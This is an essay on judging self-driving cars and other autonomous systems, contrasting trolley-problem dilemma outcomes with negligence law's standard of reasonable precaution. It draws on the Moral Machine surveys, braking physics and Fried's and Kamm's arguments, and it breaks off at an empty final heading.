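# Judging autonomous systems by reasonable precaution or by dilemma outcomes

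## Two ways to judge a machine that can cause harm

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, at least for a time, without a person directing each one. There are two established ways to judge its conduct when it harms someone, or might. The first is to judge the dilemma outcome, which is the result of a forced choice where every option harms someone and whoever poses the case stipulates the harms in advance. The second is to judge whether the system and the people behind it took reasonable precaution, meaning the safety measures a careful actor would take given how likely and severe the harm was and how burdensome the measures were. The use of dilemmas comes from moral philosophy, and the precaution standard comes from negligence law. Much of the debate between the two approaches concerns automated driving systems, which are hardware and software that do the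 whole driving task without a human driver, at least under set conditions.

A single scene can raise both questions. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) opens with a self-driving car heading for a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. The car cannot brake hard enough to stop in time, or even to slow to a survivable speed. It can stay on the road and hit the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger. Asking whom it should hit takes the car's speed and position as given. A negligence lawyer would ask about the seconds before, and why the car was going that fast past a rock big enough to hide a child.

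A rough calculation shows how much those seconds matter. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. It needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. If the child appears 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one is still going about 40 km/h when it reaches the child. On these figures, only the faster car faces the dilemma. This doesn't settle whether 30 km/h was the right speed, since a car that slowed to a crawl beside every rock and parked van would be of little use.

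### The trolley case and its move to the road

The trolley case began as a side example in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Either can save five people by causing one death, yet most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge must not frame anybody. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference by holding that it is sometimes permissible to cause a death that one foresees but does not intend. Foot preferred to explain it by the kinds of duty involved. The driver has two conflicting negative duties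 (duties not to injure), so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to break a negative duty to bring aid, and the duty to bring aid is generally weaker.

Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), she gave the decision to a bystander near a switch, who can kill one person by throwing it or let five die by doing nothing. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander should not throw the switch, but Thomson thought the bystander may. Lillehammer records in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays, that she later changed her mind. Lillehammer also describes a looser use of the name, which covers any schematic thought experiment where a few people choose among a few acts with fixed outcomes. The debate about cars uses the name in this looser sense, for a case where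 harm is unavoidable, outcomes are certain, and the agent chooses who suffers. Foot remarked that in real life the man's death would hardly ever be certain, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on.

These stories begin when the danger is already present. Thomson's driver steps on the brakes and they fail, but she doesn't discuss who last inspected them. She did consider earlier fault in one variant, where a surgeon's five patients need new organs because he carelessly gave them a harmful chemical. She asked whether this history permits him to cut up a healthy young man to save them, and answered that it does not. She was interested in whether the carelessness changed what the surgeon may do now, while a negligence court would decide the case on the carelessness itself.

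*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) traces how the trolley problem came to be applied to vehicles. In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose programmers had to decide in advance whether it would run into pedestrians when that got dying patients to hospital sooner. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested in 2009 that driverless trains might make trolley cases real. In November 2012 Gary Marcus gave a version in the *New Yorker*, quoted in Boing Boing's *Google’s driver-less cars and robot morality* (2012). In his example, a car going fifty miles an hour on a bridge meets an errant school bus carrying forty children, and must either swerve, risking its owner's life, or keep going and risk the children's. Newspapers took up the subject around 2015, and researchers then built the Moral Machine, a website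 that put such choices to millions of people. A contributor to the robotics site Robohub complained that journalists, regulators and academics had come to ask "who to kill" more than any other question, and that an influential working group had briefly ranked the trolley problem among the most significant barriers in the field.

In Goodall's description of the trolley problem applied to automated cars, the car replaces the trolley, its software replaces the bystander, and a tunnel wall or a steep drop replaces the second track. Thomson's bystander decides on the spot, whereas programmers may have written the car's response years before the crash. People therefore choose a company's policy for unavoidable crashes in advance and with time to think, as they do its precautions. The two approaches differ in how much of the situation they treat as fixed. The dilemma question begins once the car's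 speed, distance and road position have ruled out every harmless option, while the precaution question covers those choices too.

### What negligence asks

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a person is liable for it when it harms someone to whom they owed that care. The classic definition, from the English case *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), is omitting something a reasonable person would do, or doing something a prudent and reasonable person would not. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on building legal rules into autonomous vehicles, treats that definition as central both to evaluating a vehicle's behaviour and to assessing its makers' liability. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and injury, and Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) discusses how each applies to AI.

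A duty of care is rarely hard to establish. Courts now tend to treat it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and a car company would have trouble denying that it owes this duty to a child beside the road.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care a court requires of the defendant. The standard is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case, in which a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself, tried to reduce the danger, made it worse, and burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court believed that he had done his best but still held him liable. A developer's good intentions would not be a defence either. On Choi's account, following industry practice is not enough if the whole industry falls below an acceptable level of precaution, although the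 law does not expect a developer to adopt research that few people have yet put into practice. Economists state the test as the Hand formula, under which a firm owes a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of harm times its size (B < P × L).

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. If the child in the tunnel scene had appeared 5 metres ahead, even a car travelling at 30 km/h would have hit the child, so the company could argue that excessive speed did not cause the collision, though it might still have made the injuries worse. A company might also argue that the AI system was an independent actor whose conduct broke the chain of causation. Choi finds this unpersuasive because a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls is responsible for foreseeable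 kinds of harm, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how the harm would occur.

Finally, there must be an injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic citation, but no one can sue that driver for negligence.

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, for instance because a safer design was reasonably available, and in principle not on whether anyone was careless. In practice the difference is small. Choi observes that courts meant product liability to be strict but have since based most of it on notions of reasonableness that resemble negligence. The remaining difference is the legal fiction that a product can be at fault independently of the people who made it. There is also some doubt about whether an AI system is a "product" when teams of people keep adjusting it after release.

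### Before the event and after it

Courts judge breach ex ante, by what was known or knowable at the time of the choice, rather than ex post, by what happened afterwards. A standard English example is the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). A hospital had kept anaesthetic in glass ampoules immersed in sterilising fluid, the fluid had got in through cracks too fine to see, and two patients were left permanently paralysed. According to the law-study site e-lawresources, the court found no breach because nobody at the time knew that anaesthetic could become contaminated in this way. Lord Denning, quoted by the study site tutor2u, said a court must not look at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that stored its ampoules in the same way after the danger became known would have had no such excuse, and neither would a car company after its first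 collision of a given type.

Ordinary moral judgement separates precaution from outcome less strictly. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If he never needs to brake suddenly, he will reproach himself only for a slight lapse. If a child runs out and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for a death. The negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs out. Negligence law in effect combines the two points of view. It judges ex ante whether conduct was careless, but imposes liability only if the conduct causes an injury.

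### The machine, the design and the firm

People who argue about a collision are often judging different things. An investigator of the tunnel scene could examine the car's behaviour on that one occasion, such as when its sensors detected the child and how soon it braked. The investigator could instead examine the car's design, including whatever rule sets its speed near places where a person might be out of sight. That rule operates in every car in the fleet every day. Or the investigator could examine the firm's conduct, including what it tested, which near misses it knew about, and why it released the car on roads like that one.

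After a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise was in a collision with a pedestrian, it carried out a pullover manoeuvre that a recall of 950 vehicles later identified as the safety defect. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing responsibility for AI systems, focuses on the developer's decisions rather than the car's "choice" after the impact, which is hard to interpret. Waymo and Mobileye had publicly documented that their vehicles come to a safe stop after a collision, and the paper takes this as strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. It also treats the company as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed.

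The two verdicts can differ, because a well-designed car will sometimes hit a child it could not avoid, and a firm that tested almost nothing may go years without an accident. Strictly speaking, only people and companies can be negligent, because only they owe duties. Calling a car negligent is shorthand for saying that it drove worse than a careful driver would have, and this can obscure the role of the people whose decisions made it drive that way. Choi's main complaint about AI regulation is similarly that it focuses on the technical features of systems and overlooks the people who design, test and maintain them.

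### The argument for precaution

The case for judging autonomous systems by precaution has three premises.

1. We should judge conduct on what the actor could have known when choosing it.
2. Most harm from autonomous systems comes from risks they run in ordinary operation, and little of it from forced choices.
3. Negligence law has a workable method for judging such risks.

If all three premises are true, safety assessors should consider precaution. The premises don't rule out considering dilemmas too; excluding dilemmas would require a further argument. Critics dispute each premise.

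Nagel is the obvious source of doubt about the first way. He grants that it seems irrational to blame one driver more than another because of where a child happened to be, but he holds that actual results do influence culpability and that we can see this beforehand. A parent who has left the bath running with the baby in it knows, while climbing the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it is alive. He thinks this conflict has no satisfactory solution. The difficulty is perhaps less acute for safety assessment than for blame, since an assessor who has to approve a car before release has no outcome to look at.

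The second premise is an empirical claim. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, doubts that any driver or autonomous car will ever have to solve a trolley problem, and Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that many other design choices matter far more morally. Goodall points to some of them, such as how far to stay from a pedestrian and how closely to follow the car in front. Each choice carries a small risk, but software repeats it across a whole fleet until crashes result. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) also stressed keeping risk from building up. One wanted vehicles to detect and signal changes as early as possible. Another thought they should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even if that meant breaking the speed limit, when obeying it would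 be more dangerous. Wallach and Allen, however, expected dilemmas to become more likely as traffic grew more complex. Nyholm's defence of the trolley comparison does not depend on how often dilemmas occur. He argues that the comparison helps either directly, by raising issues that matter for cars, or indirectly, because working out where it fails shows what does matter. Records of real collisions are better evidence of how often forced choices occur than opinions about driving.

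Doubts about the third premise come mostly from lawyers and economists. Choi concedes that reasonableness works well where a community shares its norms, but long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have produced factions and little evidence that any one approach is safer. He suggests that the standard for doctors and lawyers, which measures conduct against established professional custom, may suit AI developers better for now. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that software agents may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict, which makes a developer's negligence hard to prove. Economic analysts of law disagree over whether liability should depend on carelessness at all. Richard Posner favours negligence because he thinks a firm should pay only for accidents that were worth preventing. Others, following Guido Calabresi, prefer strict liability, under which a firm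 pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Such a firm would spend on safety for as long as the spending saved more than it cost, and would have a reason to look for precautions that no court had yet demanded.

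## What dilemma tests measure and what they leave out

The best-known research on driverless-car dilemmas measured what people think a car should do when it can no longer avoid hurting somebody. The results are evidence about public opinion. They can help show how much of the harm autonomous systems do on the road comes from forced choices only if the dilemmas resemble real collisions, and critics have mostly argued that the resemblance is poor.

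### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of US residents, who were recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median rating for the most moral programming was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

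Participants answered differently when they thought about owning the car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with someone else, in particular a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that minimised casualties. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the one that killed its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 when asked which they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to have cars that would sacrifice their passengers, while they themselves ride in one that protects its passengers.

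A government could require all cars to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. Bonnefon and colleagues infer that such a rule might cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off cars that are safer overall. Their argument is stronger the rarer forced choices are, because the rule could then save fewer lives. The purchase ratings should be treated with some caution, because participants gave them while imagining their own death and a relative's. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that public feeling about such a new issue may not last. None of the six surveys asked whether people would buy a car that drove more slowly past places where a pedestrian might be hidden.

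### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website in ten languages. In each session, visitors saw 13 crashes and clicked on the outcome they preferred for each, with the car either staying on course or swerving. In the paper's example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

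The scenarios varied nine things: whether the victims were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Because several of these changed at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each attribute changes a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so they survived in roughly three out of four choices between the two. Preferences also differed by region. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi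 Arabia, and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American countries.

The Moral Machine's sample was self-selected, and Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat it as conclusive evidence of what societies want. A more basic problem is that visitors had to pick a victim. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some of their 2,352 American and British participants a third option, treating both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose one group saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% wanted equal treatment even for children and elderly people, where the Moral Machine had found one of its strongest preferences.

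The Moral Machine team objected to the wording in a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article. The first two options described killing one group to save another, but the third did not use the word "kill". The team suggested "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" as an equally accurate description of the third. They also released answers from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor and could put it in the middle. These visitors still favoured the young, larger numbers, humans and people crossing legally, but most often chose equality on gender and fitness. On social status, visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider. Each slider began at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where it ended up.

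Respondents prefer to save more people under all three methods. Their preferences about which kinds of people to save depend a good deal on how the researcher asks, so a regulator would have weak grounds for building any of those preferences into a car.

### What the cases assume

A trolley case combines unavoidable harm, a choice of victims and certain outcomes. The Moral Machine assumed that its cars recognised every character and predicted every death with 100% certainty. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

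Goodall lists four common criticisms of dilemma cases. The first is that they present a false dilemma by allowing only two options. In the tunnel case, the car might steer as close to the wall as it could without touching it, and the child might move just enough to survive. The second is that the cases fix their outcomes in advance, while real outcomes depend on details such as age and sobriety. In a comparable crash, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk passenger twice as likely as a sober one. The third is that the cases assume perfect knowledge. A real car might have to decide whether to change lanes given 90% confidence that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and 98% confidence that its blind spot is clear. The fourth is that the premise is unrealistic, because most drivers will never be in a fatal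 collision, let alone one that leaves them time to reflect.

Goodall accepts much of this, though he defends the two-option format because it keeps discussion simple. He worries that people who dismiss the trolley problem will also dismiss the ethics of driving altogether. A driver who takes a slight risk to avoid a jaywalker has made an ethical decision, even though nobody dies and the driver may not notice making one.

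Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, give three reasons why programming a car for a crash is unlike deciding what to do about a trolley. First, programmers have time to plan, work in groups, and can consider far more facts than a lone bystander can. Second, trolley cases set aside questions of moral and legal responsibility, which any real crash would raise. Third, the facts in trolley cases are known, whereas programmers have to reason about probabilities. Nyholm and Smids still think carmakers should prepare cars for unavoidable crashes, because failing to do so would mean knowingly giving up a responsibility.

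Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, observes that the law gives human drivers some leniency in an emergency because they have no time to think. A car's designers do have time, so they don't have that excuse. A court considering negligence could therefore ask whether a company took reasonable care over how its cars respond to an unavoidable crash, just as it could ask about their speed or following distance.

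In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, makes the objection closest to the precaution standard. He argues that the prudent strategy is often to drive carefully enough to avoid the dilemma or lessen the harm, for instance by stopping quickly. He reasons that poor decisions by human drivers, such as speeding, drinking and texting, contribute to the vast majority of crashes. The Moral Machine's printed example involves a brake failure, but Davnall notes that such failures are rare in modern vehicles and seldom unpredictable, and that a self-driving car should monitor its brakes and require a service long before they fail.

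Smith's argument works best for emergencies that the car itself would have caused, and is less reassuring about those that other people cause. In Nyholm and Smids's main example, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. More caution by the car would not have kept the truck in its lane, though a lower speed might have given both vehicles more room. Smith grants that dilemmas are relevant. He points out that automatic emergency braking and steering systems could already face them, because they engage just before a crash, yet carmakers still sell these systems and they still save lives.

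### Steering, braking and grip

Davnall goes further than the other critics and argues that the dilemma has a general solution. She considers a well-maintained car that cannot avoid a collision and can either brake in a straight line or swerve while braking. The car would hit a different object in each case, and neither object is another road vehicle. She argues that the car should always brake in a straight line.

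The argument rests on how tyres hold the road. When a tyre rolls, the patch of rubber touching the road is momentarily at rest against it, so static friction applies. When the tyre slides, only the weaker kinetic friction is available. The maximum static friction works like a budget, and braking and turning both draw on it. In a common approximation,

(braking)² + (turning)² ≤ (grip)²,

where each term is an acceleration. If the tyres can supply 7 metres per second squared in all, a car that uses 5 for turning has about 4.9 left for braking. If it demands more than the total, it skids.

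A swerving car therefore either hits things faster than it needed to or risks losing control. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skid can become a spin, and the car may then strike something side-on, where it protects its occupants poorly. For an impact at 30 mph (48 km/h), she cites a 25% risk of death for the driver in a side impact and 3% in a frontal one.

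The tunnel scene shows how little room there may be for a choice. On the figures used earlier, a car at 50 km/h that detects the child 12 metres ahead is about 5 metres away by the time it reacts. Even if it then uses all its grip to steer, it moves less than half a metre sideways before reaching the child, which is too little to avoid a collision. To move a metre and a half, it would have to detect the child about 16 metres ahead, and from about 21 metres it could stop in time. Between those distances the car does have a choice, but the collision speeds differ greatly. If it brakes, it hits the child at 30 km/h or less, and if it swerves, it hits the tunnel entrance at close to 50 km/h.

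The same calculation at 100 km/h is less favourable to Davnall. The car could swerve around an obstacle but not stop in time if it were between about 32 and 69 metres away, and at 32 metres a car that braked in a straight line would still hit it at about 80 km/h. Davnall replies that on fast roads any swerve sharp enough to avoid the obstacle is wildly risky, because the car is so likely to lose control. That is plausible for most roads, but it depends on how likely the car is to lose control, and better tyres and control software might reduce that risk.

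In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) responds to an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that a crash can be unavoidable while the car keeps enough control to choose a victim. Himmelreich argues that a slow car is unlikely to face an unavoidable crash, and a fast one is unlikely to have enough control. The figures above largely support him at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, however, a car can be unable to avoid a crash but still able to choose a victim, provided that it keeps its grip.

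Davnall's other argument is that a swerve can be worth its risks only if the car can determine that it would hit something much less important than what lies ahead. Its sensors cannot detect whether a pedestrian is drunk, and they may not show how many people are standing behind the ones in front. Children in the road may jump back onto the pavement, into the path of the swerve. The car could look up people's ages or criminal records only if it constantly collected data on everyone nearby, which would be a gross invasion of privacy. In 2016, Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer whom Davnall quotes, said that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes".

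Davnall is much less sure about cases that involve a second vehicle. She calls the truck case "absurdly complex" and says only that braking is unlikely to make it worse. In another example, a tarpaulin blows in front of a car that has a large truck close behind it. Braking as hard as possible would risk a serious collision to avoid a harmless one. Her rule is therefore a strong default for a lone car in a town and a weaker one in dense or fast traffic. She defends it by comparing the risks that designers can know about in advance, so her answer to the dilemma is an ex ante judgement.

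### What an unrealistic case can still show

Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that cars will never face a trolley case, but he denies that this makes the cases irrelevant. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law describes real gases well under a broad range of conditions. Keeling thinks idealised dilemmas can similarly isolate the features of an act that make it right or wrong.

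Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the motorcyclist hit and kill the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake. If he is right, minimising harm cannot be a car's only ethical consideration, because the difference between causing a death and allowing one also matters. He is responding to three researchers who called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of any driver. A main goal need not be the only one, so the example refutes a stronger view than the one they stated. It would still be a useful warning to a company that planned to program its cars only to minimise harm.

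Keeling's reply about uncertainty uses the standard model of decisions under risk. The car considers the possible states of the world, such as the pedestrian stepping out or staying put, and picks the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ),

where cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief in state i, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the action would lead to in that state. Trolley cases help to settle the values u. The probabilities come in separately, and Keeling sees no point in calculating an expected value before deciding what is valuable. Davnall, following the legal scholar Barbara Fried, denies that anyone can settle the values first and add the risks afterwards.

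Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. One compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. Keeling concedes that real cars could not run such algorithms, because they would lack the information and because engineers mostly train driving systems rather than write explicit rules for them. He wants trolley cases to inform the car's designers instead. He also opposes letting opinion surveys settle the car's values. Himmelreich had argued that trolley cases call for one person's moral judgement when society needs a compromise. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the result, but adds that a majority might favour an immoral rule. Bigman and Gray make a similar point when they ask what would have happened if people using the Moral Machine had been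 made to choose between black and white pedestrians.

Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, denies that uncertainty makes real driving fundamentally different from dilemmas. He argues that it can help to work out what to do when outcomes are certain before considering a similar case with risk, and that it is easy to write dilemmas that include the risks. In one of his, a self-driving car comes round a sharp bend on a cliff road and finds a bus in its lane. If the car continues, the bus driver will almost certainly try to swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its single occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely.

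The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car continues and about 0.4 if it hits the wall, even if the remaining 1% meant the death of everyone on the bus. The conflict of interests remains even though the outcomes are uncertain, so Berkey has answered the objection that dilemmas need certainty. He has not answered Smith, because the case begins after the car has come round a bend too fast to stop in time, and a negligence lawyer would start with that speed.

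Goodall's own defence of dilemmas is more modest. He treats them as edge cases, extreme inputs that show whether a rule gives bad results. Suppose a company programs its cars always to maximise overall safety, and one of them must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The car would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find that unfair, and the rule would penalise a rider for taking a precaution. A company can use this thought experiment as an inexpensive extra safety test and find the problem before it releases the car, whether or not any car ever meets two such motorcyclists.

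### How often cars face a forced choice

None of these replies shows that dilemmas are common, and most do not depend on dilemmas being common. Awad and colleagues call the frequency "extremely hard to estimate", because drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and drivers who survive may not have noticed one. They add that society has to agree on what cars should do in dilemmas, however rare. Bonnefon and colleagues say that dilemmas seem unlikely but are bound to occur once millions of self-driving cars are on the road.

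Forced choices probably will occur, but they could still cause little of the harm. If one injury crash in a thousand involved a forced choice, a large fleet would produce such crashes regularly, and the other 999 would still need a different explanation. Public attention is a poor guide to how common forced choices are. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, write that accident scenarios have dominated discussion, although the cars also raise questions about how to behave around human drivers and who is responsible for a crash.

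Self-driving cars could provide better evidence than human drivers do. Goodall notes that if a car's software weighs risks explicitly, investigators can ask for its calculations after a crash or near miss to trace why it acted as it did. To count a crash as a forced choice, they would need to find that the car had at least two possible manoeuvres and that each would have hurt someone different. They would also have to decide how far back to look, since a crash can be a forced choice in its final second even if the car could have prevented it by slowing down three seconds earlier.

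## Certain outcomes versus risks of harm

Programmers decide how a car will drive long before anyone knows whom it will encounter. The argument for precaution assumes that we should judge their decision by what they could have known at the time. The importance of this assumption is easy to miss in trolley cases, because their outcomes are certain and judgements made before and after the act rest on the same facts. On the road the two judgements can differ, and the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that the lessons of trolley cases are therefore of very little use in regulating accidents.

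### Fried's argument

*What does matter?* (Fried, 2012) begins with the trolley cases from which the principles are drawn and lists four features these cases share. The consequences of each choice are certain, the people choosing are individuals rather than institutions, and the potential victims are identifiable and close by. The decision also happens only once, so nobody asks how the same principle would work across a large number of cases. Principles drawn from such cases apply to harm that is certain and victims who can be identified.

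Her next premise is that, outside crime, virtually all harm comes from socially useful conduct that puts unidentified people at some risk, such as driving, building bridges or selling medicines. Her example is a vaccine that kills one recipient in a million. If 10 million people get it, about ten will die, although each person's risk is tiny and nobody can say in advance who the ten will be. Driving software is more like the vaccine than like a single driver, because a whole fleet poses the same small risks.

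The last premise appears in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (Fried, 2012). Fried argues that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the event. A ban on harming people therefore either covers risk, and forbids driving, surgery and nearly everything else, or covers only completed harm, and forbids nothing in advance because no harm has happened yet. Most theorists respond by banning only wrongful harm, which people cause by failing to take due care. Fried finds that these theorists either postpone saying how much care is due or weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the value of the activity, much as the Hand formula does. She concludes that cost-benefit analysis is "the only game in town" for setting standards of conduct.

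Her position is more cautious than that phrase suggests. She doubts cost-benefit analysis as governments practise it, and she puts the burden on its opponents to offer another rule without claiming to have proved that none exists. Her definition of adding up gains and losses across people is also broad enough to include schemes that give extra weight to some people's losses.

The vaccine example also supports judging conduct by what was known beforehand. Suppose a regulator approves the vaccine because it will save thousands of lives, one recipient dies, and a court rules that the company should never have sold it. The company now has to decide whether to keep selling it. If the death was among those everybody expected, nobody has learned anything new about the risk, and the reasons for selling the vaccine are as good as before.

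### Artificial cases as experiments

Frances Kamm, who imagined the self-driving ambulance in 1996, defends artificial cases as a kind of controlled experiment. A chemist can test an ingredient by comparing two samples that differ only in that ingredient, and Kamm similarly compares invented cases that differ in as few respects as possible. In a lecture on the trolley problem, Kamm (2024) compares the trolley case with Transplant, in which killing one person would provide organs to save five. One person dies and five are saved in both cases, so the numbers cannot be the reason most people accept turning the trolley but reject the transplant. Real collisions would be less suitable for this kind of comparison because speed, visibility and the conduct of everyone involved would all vary at once.

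The method is good at separating reasons that usually occur together, but it cannot show the effect of anything it holds constant. If the outcomes are certain and the victims identifiable in every case, the experiment cannot show how much those features influenced people's answers. Fried suspects the influence is large. She finds that philosophers who relied on these features generally have no clear intuitions about cases without them, such as ordinary risk regulation.

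Kamm varies the certainty of the outcome in a pair of cases that Fried discusses in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* A town first considers letting its ambulance speed, which will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm would allow this because people often accept small risks of death to improve their chances of survival. The town then considers committing the driver not to brake for a pedestrian whenever braking would lead to five patients' deaths. Kamm would forbid this, even if the pedestrian had agreed to the policy earlier, because by the time the driver must choose, the risk can no longer be in the pedestrian's interest.

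Fried accepts that most people react differently to the two cases, but she thinks the emotional force of a particular person's imminent death explains this better than any moral difference does. Kamm's comparison cannot settle the matter, since it shows that people respond differently but not that this difference should guide policy. It does identify a problem for car companies, which have to answer both of Kamm's questions at the same time because they set a car's speed and its response to a pedestrian directly ahead before the car leaves the factory.

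### What each person could accept

Contractualists hold that conduct is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The contractualist T. M. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, so small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a grave harm to one. In his example, a man called Jones is trapped under live transmission wires and in severe pain. His rescuers must free him at once, even if this interrupts a World Cup match for hundreds of millions of viewers. Yet Scanlon would let a company build new transmission towers if it takes adequate precautions, even if it knows that some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's.

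These verdicts depend on when people make their objections. If everyone knew their own fate in advance, the person whom the vaccine will kill would reject vaccination, and the person who will die in a crash would reject driving. Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a term from the philosopher John Broome. Ex ante contractualists avoid it by considering each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A one-in-a-million chance of death is then a small burden, which protection from a serious disease can outweigh for the person who bears it.

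This approach allows ordinary life to continue while letting each person object on their own behalf. Someone who lives at a corner where a fleet of driverless taxis turns round, and who never rides in one, could object that their own prospects had worsened, even if injuries across the city had fallen. A cost-benefit total would not reflect that objection unless someone had added a weight for it.

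Where risks and benefits are evenly spread, however, the policy that gives each person the best prospects also has the best total. Fried concludes that contractualists then arrive at cost-benefit analysis through a longer argument. They can reply that they have a better reason for the same answer, and Fried allows that a different rationale may matter. A case by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz raises a more serious difficulty. A hundred people are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. One bystander can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia as a result. Otherwise the mine will injure one of the workers, nobody knows which, and the injury will be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

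If the pneumonia counts as 1, each worker's objection to leaving the mine is

1/100 × 10 = 0.1.

The bystander's objection to disarming the mine is 1, which is larger than any single worker's objection, so if we compare people one at a time, the bystander may leave the mine armed. If we instead add up the workers' expected injuries, the total is 10, so the bystander should disarm it. Almost everyone prefers the second answer. A car designer could face a similar choice if hard braking were certain to hurt the passenger's neck slightly, while gentle braking would badly injure one unknown member of a crowd. Ex ante contractualism is therefore most convincing when everyone faces similar risks, and least convincing when one person is certain to suffer a small loss and many others each face a small chance of a much larger one.

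### Fair terms between strangers

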